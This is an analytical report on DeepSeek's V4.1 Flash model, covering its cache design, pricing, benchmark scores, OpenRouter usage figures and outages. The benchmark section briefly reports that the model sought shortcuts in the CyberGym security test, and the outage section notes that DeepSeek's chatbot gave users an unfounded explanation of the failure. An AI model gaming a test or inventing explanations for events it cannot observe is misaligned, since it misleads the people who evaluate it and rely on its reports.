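The KV cache is only a quarter the size of V4 Flash's, mostly because it stores each number in half a byte and only four layers produce entries for older text, which the other layers read. The encoder-decoder accounts for less of the reduction. Three of the four layers combine every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps one entry per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. An entry takes 288 bytes and its index another 68, so the total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek gives. If all 38 layers that look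 at older text stored their own entries, the cache would take about 10,300 bytes per token.

V4.1 Flash combines fewer tokens into each entry than V4 Flash did, so it preserves older text in finer detail while using less space. But it still picks only 512 entries for each new token, and DeepSeek warns that it may pick the wrong ones in situations its tests did not cover.

### What does DeepSeek charge?

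TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the new prices from a notice to developers. The table compares them with earlier prices for V4 Flash, in yuan per million tokens. Where a cell has two prices, the second is the peak price.

| | V4 Flash, June | V4 Flash, from 17 August | V4.1 Flash, from 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
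| Uncached input | 1 | 1.5 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Output | 2 | 4.5 / 9 | 4 / 8 |

The June prices are from Token Plan's *DeepSeek API*, a page that lists what AI services cost. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives the dollar equivalents of the August prices as $0.007, $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak. DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, a post on a personal blog, lists V4.1 Flash at $0.003, $0.15 and $0.60, which matches the yuan prices.

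DeepSeek presented September's prices as a reduction. They were lower than August's, but they came less than four weeks after a steep increase. Off-peak, input cost the same as in June and output cost twice as much. At peak times, output cost four times its June price. The comparison with June is a little unfair, because developers were getting a much better model in September, but it suggests that the better design offset only part of the August increase.

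The September price cuts roughly match the changes in the model's design. The price of cached input fell most, by 60%, and the new model needs an eighth as much SSD space for its long-term cache. The price of uncached input fell by a third, while the number of parameters in use during prefill fell by 38%, from 13 billion to 8 billion. The price of output fell by 11%. V4.1 Flash uses more parameters to write a token than V4 Flash did (16 billion against 13 billion), so the savings on output must come from elsewhere, such as DSpark and the smaller cache.

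The prices of other companies that host V4.1 Flash are some evidence that DeepSeek isn't selling it below cost to attract developers. Merge, which gives developers access to many models through one interface, lists several of these companies in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. One, Luminal, charges $0.135 for uncached input and $0.54 for output at all hours, 10% less than DeepSeek's off-peak prices. It would be odd for several competitors to match DeepSeek's prices if those were far below the cost of inference. But these hosts didn't pay to develop the model, and some may be selling at a loss too.

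### What does peak pricing do?

DeepSeek introduced peak pricing on 17 August. According to its change log, the aim was to allocate resources more sensibly and encourage developers to change when they run tasks. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. Merge lists the same hours for V4.1 Flash.

A company needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them are idle the rest of the time. Suppose that DeepSeek's chips can do 100 units of work an hour, and that developers want 120 units in each of the seven peak hours and 60 in each of the other 17. DeepSeek falls short by 140 units a day, even though 680 units go unused at other times. If the higher price leads developers to move a sixth of their peak work to the evening or night, the existing chips can handle all of it.

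Some work can easily be moved to off-peak hours, when DeepSeek charges half as much. A shop can wait until midnight to have its catalogue translated, but a programmer working with an agent at 10 in the morning will either pay the higher price or use another company's model. Each of these choices either eases the shortage or at least earns DeepSeek more money. Customers abroad also help, because office hours in New York fall entirely within the off-peak period. Developers there use chips that would otherwise be less busy, and pay half as much as developers in Shanghai do during the day.

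Peak pricing has no effect on the free app, because its users pay nothing at any hour and so have no financial reason to wait until the evening. The daily quota reduces their total use but gives them no reason to shift it to quieter hours.

### What does one agent task cost?

An agent sends the whole context with every request, so caching affects its bill far more than the bill for a short chat. For example, an agent might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and make 50 requests. Each time, the model writes 500 tokens, and the agent's tools then return 1,500 tokens of new text.

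The context grows by 2,000 tokens per request, and the 50 inputs add up to 3.45 million tokens. Only 93,500 of these are new to the model: the original 20,000 plus 1,500 for each of the 49 later requests. The other 97% are repeats. The output is 25,000 tokens. At off-peak prices, the task costs:

| | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.07 yuan | – |
| Uncached input | 0.09 yuan | 3.45 yuan |
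| Output | 0.10 yuan | 0.10 yuan |
| Total | 0.26 yuan | 3.55 yuan |

Caching makes the task almost 14 times cheaper, but the saving depends on how the developer builds the agent. For example, if the agent puts the current time at the start of each request, the cache is useless and the cost rises to nearly the full 3.55 yuan.

Even with caching, repeated text accounts for a quarter of the bill, and the share grows as the task gets longer. The same task would have cost 0.42 yuan at V4 Flash's August prices, but 0.21 yuan at its June prices, less than with V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek also charges $0.75 per 1,000 web searches, so 20 searches would add 1.5 US cents, as much as all the text the model writes in this example.

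DeepSeek also has cheaper competition than it did at launch. The AI infrastructure company Yotta Labs (2026) points to GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that has cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output since 22 September. Both prices are below DeepSeek's, but Luna's cached input costs $0.01, more than three times what DeepSeek charges for the same off-peak. If both models used the same number of tokens, the example task would cost 5.5 cents with Luna, compared with 3.9 cents off-peak and 7.8 cents at peak times with V4.1 Flash. A Chinese office that runs agents during the day would therefore pay less for Luna, if it could get access to it.

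### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

However, models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured about 89,000 output tokens per task for V4.1 Flash and about 62,000 for its predecessor. At off-peak prices, that output costs 0.36 yuan with V4.1 Flash and 0.28 yuan with the older model at its August price. The output for each task therefore costs 28% more, even though the price per token fell by 11%.

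Whether the whole task costs more depends on how much the model reads. A difficult maths problem has a short input, so nearly all the cost is output and the newer model is more expensive. If the agent in the earlier example wrote 89,000 tokens instead of 25,000, its task would cost 0.52 yuan with V4.1 Flash. With the older model and 62,000 tokens of output, it would cost 0.59 yuan, because V4.1 Flash's cheaper input slightly more than offsets its longer output.

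Developers can shorten the output by choosing a lower reasoning effort, a setting from 1 to 100 that controls how long the model reasons before answering. During training, DeepSeek deducted points for long reasoning, but fewer at higher settings. The API offers levels of 50, 75 and 100. In DeepSeek's tests, raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens used at the maximum. DeepSeek's published scores all use the maximum setting, so developers who want those results have to pay for the longest output.

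### How good is the model?

The technical report compares V4.1 Flash with rival models available in early September. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 90.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder, needs expert knowledge) | 31.2 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
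| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 62.7 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 54.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 90.9 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 94.1 | 93.4 |

Kimi K3 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the last two columns show models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V4.1 Flash kept up with or beat the American models on everyday agent work, but was well behind on the hardest tasks. DeepSeek says the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the gap on the hardest tasks is probably wider now.

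DeepSeek ran the tests of its own model, and the results depend on the set-up. On DeepSWE, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2% with the agent program that the benchmark's rules require, but 65.6% with Codex, OpenAI's program. In August DeepSeek reported a score of 31.8% for V4 Pro on the public version of AutomationBench, and in September it reported 43.2% for the same model, probably because the benchmark had changed. DeepSeek also saw V4.1 Flash look for shortcuts in a security test called CyberGym. The model took apart core Ubuntu Linux packages to uncover vulnerabilities, so its score of 88.1% may overstate its skill.

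The 17 October version did better on the hard tasks. Its score rose from 31.2% to 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and, without tools, from 36.8% to 42.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. DeepSeek (2026) describes the version as stronger and faster, with shorter outputs, and credits a form of reinforcement learning in which the model uses feedback on its own work. Only the parameter values changed, so each token costs DeepSeek as much as before, and any saving per task comes from needing fewer tokens. DeepSeek announced no new token prices with this version.

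### Does it surpass V4 Pro?

In September DeepSeek (2026) cited tests by "multiple parties" that put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and total running time, but did not name the testers. A smaller model could plausibly overtake a larger one. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even V4 Flash, after its July update, passed V4 Pro in independent tests.

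DeepSeek's own figures support the claim for agent tasks but not for factual knowledge. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, V4.1 Flash scored 39.1% at launch and V4 Pro 42.7%. The difference was larger on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, where the two models scored 42.3% and 55.2% before the final stage of training. V4 Pro also did better on a test with long documents. V4 Pro has three times as many parameters, so it can store more facts. DeepSeek attributes V4.1 Flash's progress on agent tasks mainly to better practice tasks in training. Someone who asks about obscure history without web search may well prefer V4 Pro, which could be one reason developers objected to DeepSeek's plan to replace it.

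By keeping V4 Pro available, DeepSeek uses computing capacity it could have freed. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for every token, three times as many as V4.1 Flash for output and six times as many for input. In early September, DeepSeek charged $1.98 per million output tokens for V4 Pro off-peak, 3.3 times the price of V4.1 Flash, so developers who choose V4 Pro pay for much of the extra work. But the chips running V4 Pro could answer several times as many requests if they ran V4.1 Flash instead.

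## What do 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter measure?

V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter when the limits began. The version DeepSeek released on 17 October processed 59.2 trillion tokens there in the week from 9 to 15 November 2026. 冀 took this as a sign that DeepSeek's computing capacity had not kept up with demand. But most of these tokens were probably text that agents sent to the model repeatedly, and DeepSeek's own machines handled only about a fifth of the total. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, all 59.2 trillion tokens would cost developers roughly 9 million yuan ($1.3 million).

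### How OpenRouter routes requests

OpenRouter offered more than 500 models in August, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026). Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) says the payments company Stripe was reportedly in talks to buy the platform for about $10 billion.

The developer chooses the model, and OpenRouter chooses a company, called a provider, to run it. Closed models have few providers because only the maker and selected partners have the parameters. Open models can have many more, and OpenRouter's page for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lists 25 for the September version, with input prices from about 5 to 45 US cents per million tokens.

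Price used to decide most of these choices. In an example from OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, provider A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has recently had outages. Under the old rule, OpenRouter would keep B in reserve and pick between A and C at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A's weight would be 1 and C's 1/9, so A would get 90% of the requests. In autumn 2026 OpenRouter changed the rule to weigh speed and reliability alongside price. Developers can also ask for the fastest or cheapest provider, or name the one they want.

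OpenRouter ranks models by their total tokens across all providers. A DeepSeek model can therefore rank first in a week when other companies process most of its tokens.

### How it counts tokens

OpenRouter counts every token of input and output, including input whose KV cache the provider already has. The agent in the earlier price example made 50 requests to finish one task. That task adds 3.475 million tokens to the ranking, although it involved only 118,500 tokens of distinct text, so OpenRouter counts each distinct token about 29 times on average. The question about the highest mountain and its answer total 62 tokens, and about 56,000 such exchanges would add as many tokens as the agent's one task.

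The ranking also counts tokens equally regardless of price. DeepSeek charges 200 times as much for an output token as for a cached input token.

OpenRouter lists each version of a model separately. The October version appears as "V4.1 Flash 1017", after its release date, and the September version as "V4.1 Flash".

### From 7 to 100 trillion tokens a week

The table shows the DeepSeek version that ranked first in each of five weeks, in trillions of tokens.

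| Week in 2026 | Version | Tokens | Whole platform | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July – 2 August | V4 Flash (April) | 7.22 | 56.8 | 13% |
| 14 – 20 September | V4.1 Flash | 15.8 | 129 | 12% |
| 19 – 25 October | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 33.6 | 188 | 18% |
| 9 – 15 November | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 59.2 | 182 | 33% |
| 23 – 29 November | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 100 | 252 | 40% |

The summer figure comes from TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026), and that week's platform total comes from 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. The September figures come from 宋's *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* (2026), and the October figures from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

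The figures for late November come from 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated from third-party data. They are still credible because OpenRouter's own data are consistent with them. OpenRouter reports 250 trillion tokens for the whole platform in the last full week of November. Its *LLM Rankings* list the October version at 77.8 trillion in the week to 7 December, down 28%, which implies about 108 trillion the week before.

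Even after that fall, the October version had about six times as many tokens as the next entry, the September version, which had 13 trillion. Large swings are normal in this ranking. In the same week, usage of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65% and usage of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose 46%.

### Did usage really quadruple in two months?

冀 writes that usage of the model grew by nearly three times between the week of 14 September and the week of the limits, meaning it almost quadrupled. The factor is 3.75 (59.2 divided by 15.8). The earlier figure is for the September version in its first full week, and the later one is for the October version in its fourth.

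In mid-November, OpenRouter's list of DeepSeek models still showed 18.5 trillion tokens for the September version, apparently covering one week. If the two versions count as one model, usage grew almost fivefold.

However, some of this growth came from developers who had been using DeepSeek's previous model. The July version of V4 Flash processed another 9.44 trillion tokens in the September week, but only 3.7 trillion by mid-November. The total for all three versions rose from 25 trillion to 81 trillion tokens, a factor of 3.2. This is the fairest of the three figures, because developers who switch between DeepSeek models don't add to the demand for them.

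OpenRouter as a whole grew by 41% over the same two months. The rest of the 3.75-fold increase came from a rise in platform share from 12% to 33%.

### What agents have to do with it

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3,130 trillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026, 25 times as many as in the previous twelve months. Customers sent more requests, and the requests became much longer.

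Agents account for about four-fifths of the increase. They sent 19% of all tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025. If the monthly shares held in that week and in the last full week of November 2026, agents' use grew from about 1 trillion to nearly 200 trillion tokens a week. All other use grew twelvefold, from about 4 trillion to 52 trillion.

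Agents made just 21% of the requests in November, but their requests are very long because they repeat the earlier context. In October, agents' requests averaged 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for human use, and 99% of agents' tokens were input.

OpenRouter can't see directly whether a person or a program is behind a request. It classifies API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, by how they behave. Each key gets a score from 0 to 1, based on seven weighted signals that include:

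- how often its requests lead to the use of a tool
- how much time passes between requests
- how many turns a request contains
- how many tools the software offers the model on average

OpenRouter classifies a key as agentic if it scores 0.5 or more, human if it scores below 0.25, and mixed otherwise. The average conversation in October had 112 turns if it came through an agentic key, but only 6 if it came through a human one. Agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for human keys, and typically sent the next request after 8.5 seconds, compared with 47 seconds.

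The labels are approximate. OpenRouter points out that a person may be closely supervising the agent behind a key labeled agentic. A program that sorts customers' emails one at a time, without tools, might score low enough to be labeled human. A developer who uses the same key for a chat window and an agent gets one label for both. But the two groups behave so differently that a slightly different threshold probably wouldn't change the overall results.

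OpenRouter's 79% applies to the whole platform, not just V4.1 Flash, but there is indirect evidence that agents also dominate V4.1 Flash's traffic. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a tracker based on OpenRouter's public pages, reports that input made up 98.6% of the tokens DeepSeek processed for the October version on 27 November, close to the 99% for agents in general.

This makes it hard to infer the number of users from the number of tokens. 59.2 trillion tokens would be about 690 million requests if each used 86,200 tokens, but 17 billion if each used 3,500. If the agents averaged 112 requests per conversation, the 690 million requests would make up only about 6 million conversations, and a single program may have run thousands of them.

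Agents also help to explain why use of a model with cheap cached input grew so much. In early January, a million tokens cost $1.00 on average through agentic keys and $0.82 through human keys. By the week of 9 November, the average had fallen to $0.12 for agentic keys and $0.41 for human keys. Developers seem to have moved much of their agents' work to cheaper models, though better caching also lowers the average price.

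### How large was DeepSeek's share?

OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November, and the October version accounted for 59.2 trillion of them, or 32.5%.

The platform total is somewhat uncertain. Vantage lists how many tokens DeepSeek's servers processed each day and their share of the platform's total. Dividing the tokens by the share gives a platform total of about 211 trillion for the same week, which would lower the model's share to 28%. OpenRouter's own total is the better basis because Vantage's daily shares are sometimes implausible. They imply a platform total of 53 trillion tokens on 17 November, compared with 32 trillion the day before.

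### What would the tokens earn?

Suppose that DeepSeek had served all 59.2 trillion tokens itself, at its off-peak prices. If 99% were input and 90% of the input was already in the cache, the bill would be:

- Cached input: 52.7 trillion tokens at 0.02 yuan per million, or 1.1 million yuan
- Uncached input: 5.9 trillion tokens at 1 yuan per million, or 5.9 million yuan
- Output: 0.6 trillion tokens at 4 yuan per million, or 2.4 million yuan

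The total is 9.3 million yuan. It depends heavily on the cache rate, because uncached input costs 50 times as much as cached input:

| Share of input in the cache | Total bill |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0 million yuan |
| 50% | 32.3 million yuan |
| 80% | 15.0 million yuan |
| 90% | 9.3 million yuan |
| 95% | 6.4 million yuan |
| 98.6% | 4.3 million yuan |

DeepSeek's cache rate for the October version on OpenRouter was 98.6% on 27 November, so assuming 90% overstates DeepSeek's income. Output was 1.4% of all tokens that day, slightly more than assumed. With both figures, the bill comes to 5.3 million yuan.

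Peak prices apply in 35 of the 168 hours in a week. If developers used the model evenly around the clock, these prices would raise the estimate from 9.3 million yuan to 11.2 million.

At 9.3 million yuan a week, the most used model on OpenRouter would bring in about 480 million yuan a year, less than half a percent of the 105.5 billion yuan that investors had reportedly just put into DeepSeek. OpenRouter is only one source of DeepSeek's income, but first place in its ranking was clearly worth far less than you would expect from the number of tokens.

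### How much did DeepSeek serve itself?

DeepSeek earned only a fraction of this amount because other companies served most of the tokens. According to Vantage's *Methodology*, the tracker takes each provider's token count from OpenRouter's public pages. It then estimates customer spending from the providers' prices, the mix of input and output and, where available, cache rates.

By this count, DeepSeek's servers processed 11.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 9 to 15 November. Even if all of them were for the October version, DeepSeek served only 19% of that version's 59.2 trillion tokens. The true share is probably very close to that figure, because the October version accounted for 99.6% of DeepSeek's traffic on 27 November and V4 Pro for the rest. Vantage estimates that DeepSeek billed about $225,000, or 1.6 million yuan, for the week.

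DeepSeek handled an even smaller share of V4.1 Flash's total tokens, about 15%, if the September version's 18.5 trillion are included. According to LLM Reference's page on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek replaced that version with the new one on its own API on 17 October, while other hosts continued to serve the old one.

These tokens also required little new computation. If the figures for 27 November are typical, only about 160 billion of the week's 11.5 trillion tokens were uncached input, and another 160 billion were output. DeepSeek could use its KV cache for the rest. The OpenRouter ranking is therefore weak evidence that demand had outgrown DeepSeek's computing power. If it had, most of the demand must have come from customers who don't appear in the ranking.

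DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter increased after it limited free users. It stayed between 1.5 and 2 trillion tokens a day until 22 November, then rose to 6.2 trillion on the 27th, when DeepSeek was the platform's largest provider. But DeepSeek had already served more than 3 trillion tokens on some days in late October and early November, before falling to about 0.7 trillion on 5 November. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that DeepSeek deliberately moved capacity from free users to paying customers, since a change in how OpenRouter chooses providers could produce similar swings.

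Other hosts also benefit from the model's popularity. On 27 November the American provider DeepInfra processed 2.27 trillion tokens with the October version, at a cache rate of 95.7%. Across hosts of the September version, cache rates range from 31% to 96%, and the average input price after cache discounts ranges from 0.7 to 21 US cents per million tokens. Only the company that holds a cached copy can use it, so a developer whose requests move between providers may pay repeatedly for the same text.

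### What does the ranking leave out?

Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that customers run on their own machines, and chatbot apps and websites. The ranking therefore omits conversations in DeepSeek's free app and requests from developers who pay DeepSeek directly.

Usage outside OpenRouter can be much larger. OpenCode, an open-source project whose platform gives programmers access to V4 Flash, reported that the model processed 8 trillion tokens there on 1 August alone, according to TechNode. The top-ranked version of V4 Flash on OpenRouter processed 7.22 trillion in the entire week, so not all of OpenCode's traffic can have gone through that entry.

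Free offers can also inflate usage. Of OpenCode's 8 trillion tokens, 5 trillion came from free trials and developers paid for only 3 trillion.

OpenRouter's ranking also includes free models. A free version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was in ninth place in early December, with 4.56 trillion tokens in a week. On 26 August Vantage estimated that about 5.2 trillion of the platform's 18.3 trillion tokens brought in no income. Most of these (4 trillion) came from "stealth" models, which companies let developers try under a code name before the official release.

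V4.1 Flash's 59.2 trillion tokens were for a paid entry, so this kind of free use doesn't explain its first place. Such use adds to the platform total, so the model's share of paid tokens was probably higher than a third. But several hosts of V4.1 Flash offered discounts of 20% to 50%, and an app that pays OpenRouter for its users' free trials would look like any other paying customer. Some of the demand may disappear when these discounts and trials end.

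### Most of the money goes to closed models

Open-weight models processed 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 9 November, up from 31% in the first week of December 2025. Closed models processed only about a quarter of the tokens but still received nearly three quarters of the spending, so they must cost customers roughly eight times as much per token on average.

The difference can be much greater between individual models. On 27 November, Anthropic processed 267 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 for OpenRouter customers. These tokens cost customers about $395,000 at the average prices Vantage lists after cache discounts. DeepSeek processed 23 times as many tokens with the October version of V4.1 Flash and earned about $80,000, so customers paid more than 100 times as much per token for Claude Opus 5.5.

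Spending is also an imperfect measure of importance. A developer may use an expensive model for a few difficult steps and V4.1 Flash for hundreds of easy ones, and need both to finish the job. But developers' willingness to pay so much more suggests that the cheap model can't replace the expensive one everywhere. Yicai Global reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share of spending even on classification, a fairly simple task that includes sorting customers' requests. V4.1 Flash was the only Chinese model among the leaders there.

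Paid use of OpenRouter grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, while spending grew 8.4-fold. Someone who follows only the token ranking would greatly overestimate how fast spending in the market is growing.

### Are Chinese models ahead of American ones?

Chinese news reports regularly use OpenRouter's data to compare China and the United States. In September, 宋 reported that Chinese models had processed 67.46 trillion tokens in a week and American models 14.21 trillion, hence the factor of 4.7 in the headline. The article describes 129 trillion tokens as the world's total use of large AI models, but that figure covers only OpenRouter.

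The comparison counts only the models that made the ranking. Yicai Global's figures for October, for example, cover the top nine. A large share of the tokens belongs to models outside this group and is not assigned to either country (figures in trillions):

| Week in 2026 | Chinese models in the ranking | American models in the ranking | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July – 2 August | 28.1 | 4.4 | 24.3 |
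| 14 – 20 September | 67.5 | 14.2 | 47.3 |
| 19 – 25 October | 93.5 | 22.5 | 72.0 |

If every unassigned token in the September week had gone to an American model, Chinese models would still have led by 67.5 trillion tokens to 61.5 trillion. In the other two weeks, the same assumption would put American models level or slightly ahead, but it is very unlikely to be true because many Chinese models fall outside the top nine. The large share of open-weight models also points to a Chinese lead, since most of the popular ones are Chinese. Chinese models therefore almost certainly process more tokens on OpenRouter than American models do, but the factor of 4.7 is not reliable.

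The factor also changes abruptly when a model enters or leaves the ranking. For the week ending 26 July, when only one American model made the list, the newspaper that published 宋's article put China's lead at 14.1 times. A week later the lead was 6.4 times, according to 界面新闻's figures. OpenRouter also publishes daily figures for the 50 most used models, which would allow a much more complete comparison.

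These comparisons count tokens by the model's country of origin, regardless of where it runs or who earns money from it. When DeepInfra runs V4.1 Flash for an American customer, the tokens count as Chinese, even though the customer pays an American company.

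## Why did DeepSeek run short of computing power?

DeepSeek probably ran short of computing power because paid use of its models, much of it by agents, grew faster than the company could get new chips, while training took up some of the chips it already had. DeepSeek doesn't publish how many chips it has or how it divides them, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. The new US rule on data centres abroad came too late to have started the limits.

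### The outage of 15 October

DeepSeek's chat service and APIs began to fail at 8:11 on Thursday 15 October. 财新网's *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出* (2026) traces the outage using DeepSeek's status page. At 9:06 DeepSeek announced that it had found the cause and was fixing it, but two minutes later the chat service stopped completely. Service returned at 13:04, after 4 hours and 52 minutes. WorkBuddy, Yuanbao and OpenRouter also failed.

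DeepSeek apologised the same day and gave API customers credit equal to what they had spent from 8 to 14 October. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026), customers reported amounts from a few Chinese cents to more than 1,000 yuan ($149). The credit was generous for five hours without service, but customers can use it only for more requests, so it did nothing to reduce the load on DeepSeek's machines.

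DeepSeek did not publish the cause of the outage. Some Chinese reports blamed a lack of computing power, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek午间已修复，崩溃时长近5小时* (2026) warned that the public record was not enough to show this. In its apology, DeepSeek promised to remove "single-point dependencies", parts whose failure stops everything that relies on them. More chips would not fix that kind of fault. The outage also began almost an hour before DeepSeek's peak hours.

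An executive at a cloud company made a similar point in 澎湃新闻's *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (2026). A provider that is short of chips can turn away some requests and keep serving the rest, so a complete failure also suggests weak operations. In 中新经纬's *崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？* (2026), an employee of another AI company suspected that a cloud partner's gateway was at fault, reasoning that DeepSeek would have fixed its own bug sooner. After the repair, DeepSeek's chatbot gave users the explanation that its servers couldn't handle so many people, according to the same article. This answer is worthless as evidence because a language model has no access to its servers' records, though one technician gave it weight.

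A shortage may still have made the outage longer. Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, told 澎湃新闻 that after a restart the servers have to load the parameters again and let users back in gradually, while people who keep pressing "retry" multiply the requests. If the failure also erases part of the KV cache, prefill takes much more computation. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 50 requests, a request halfway through has about 68,000 tokens of input, only 1,500 of them new. Without the cache, prefill for that request takes about 45 times as much computation. A company with spare servers can handle the extra load more easily.

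DeepSeek's own rules are better evidence of a shortage than the outage. It introduced peak pricing in August to spread out demand. Tian also points out that during the trial of V4.1 Flash, shortly before its release, each account could make only 20 requests at once. The normal limit for V4 Flash at the time was 2,500.

### How many outages were there?

Counts of DeepSeek's service problems in 2026 range from 10 to 57. The highest comes from 21世纪经济报道, which counted every crash and slowdown on DeepSeek's status page up to mid-November. 刘 (*DeepSeek崩了3小时仍未修复，年内已发生多次故障*, 2026) counted at least 10 large outages up to 15 October, and 赵 (*Deepseek服务器宕机，中断3小时仍未恢复*) cites a count of at least 18. The totals differ mainly because there is no agreed definition of a large outage.

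Reports about the autumn also differ. 冀 mentions at least five incidents between the start of October and mid-November, while 凤凰网科技 found seven in October alone. Seven is right for October. 中国新闻周刊's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026) gives the date of each one from the status page. *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026), a page on the tracker outages.live, which copies the status page automatically, listed nine incidents on eight days by 7 November. This matches the seven in October, two of them on the same day, plus one each on 3 and 7 November. 冀 may have left out the slowdowns.

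| Date | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Chat and API | about 2 hours |
| 8 October | Slow service | about 3 minutes |
| 12 October | Two incidents: website partly down, website and API slow | – |
| 15 October | Chat and API | 4 hours 52 minutes |
| 20 October | Web search | – |
| 27 October | API slow | – |
| 3 November | Chat and API | 110 minutes |
| 7 November | Chat, API and web search | 45 minutes |
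| about 14 November | Chat slow | 22 minutes |
| about 25 November | V4 Pro API slow | 3 minutes |
| 1 December | Platform service | – |

The status page lists the outage of 7 November as partial, while 21世纪经济报道 describes it as another large, general failure. The outage lasted less than half as long as the one four days earlier. It began at 15:11 on a Saturday, when DeepSeek charges off-peak prices, so office work is unlikely to have overloaded the servers.

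中国新闻周刊 also reports that the V4.1 Flash API was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, which it converts to 47 hours of downtime a year. A subheading puts the 47 hours next to the eight incidents, which suggests that those incidents lasted 47 hours in total. If the percentage covers all three months, the API was down for about 12 hours in that period, including nearly five on 15 October.

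The last three rows of the table come from outages.live's *DeepSeek Platform Service is not available* (2026). Ten incidents occurred in the six weeks before the limits began. Two occurred in the two and a half weeks after, compared with about four expected at the earlier rate, and neither affected the chat service. The limits may have helped, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Demand from office agents

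21世纪经济报道 attributes the growth in demand mainly to office agents, citing Tencent's WorkBuddy as its main example. According to the research firm QuestMobile, WorkBuddy had 32.35 million monthly users in September 2026, about 7.5 times as many as a quarter earlier. They used it 836 million times that month. By the end of October, its token use was about 50 times its level shortly after the launch in March. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said that WorkBuddy's tasks usually take a long time and that it uses far more tokens than the chatbot Yuanbao.

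DeepSeek's own app hardly grew over the summer. It had about 129 million monthly users in June, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026), and about 130 million in October. Unless each user began making many more requests, most of the additional demand must have come through the API.

These figures don't show how much of WorkBuddy's traffic reached DeepSeek. 21世纪经济报道 describes WorkBuddy as one of the largest outside platforms using DeepSeek's official API, but gives no token count. It reports that requests go straight to DeepSeek when users configure WorkBuddy themselves, presumably with their own DeepSeek accounts. Other requests normally go to a cloud company's copy of the model, and only the overflow goes to DeepSeek.

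Overflow could put a heavy load on DeepSeek even if it is a small share of all requests. Suppose a cloud company's copies of the model can handle 1,000 requests at once and 1,200 arrive at 10 in the morning. DeepSeek receives the other 200. If demand grows by 10%, to 1,320, the overflow grows by 60%, to 320. The overflow also arrives when DeepSeek's other customers are busiest. Requests that move to DeepSeek in the middle of a task arrive without their cache, which stays at the cloud company.

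However, the overflow is an inference. 21世纪经济报道 bases it on the fact that WorkBuddy and Yuanbao went down during several of DeepSeek's outages this year, and the simultaneous failures have other possible explanations:

- Many WorkBuddy users may have been connected through their own DeepSeek accounts.
- DeepSeek and Tencent may have relied on the same cloud gateway, which would fit the suspicion of the employee who spoke to 中新经纬.
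- People who couldn't reach DeepSeek may have switched to Yuanbao in such numbers that it failed too.

Figures for ordinary busy mornings, when nothing was broken, would be much better evidence, but neither company has published any.

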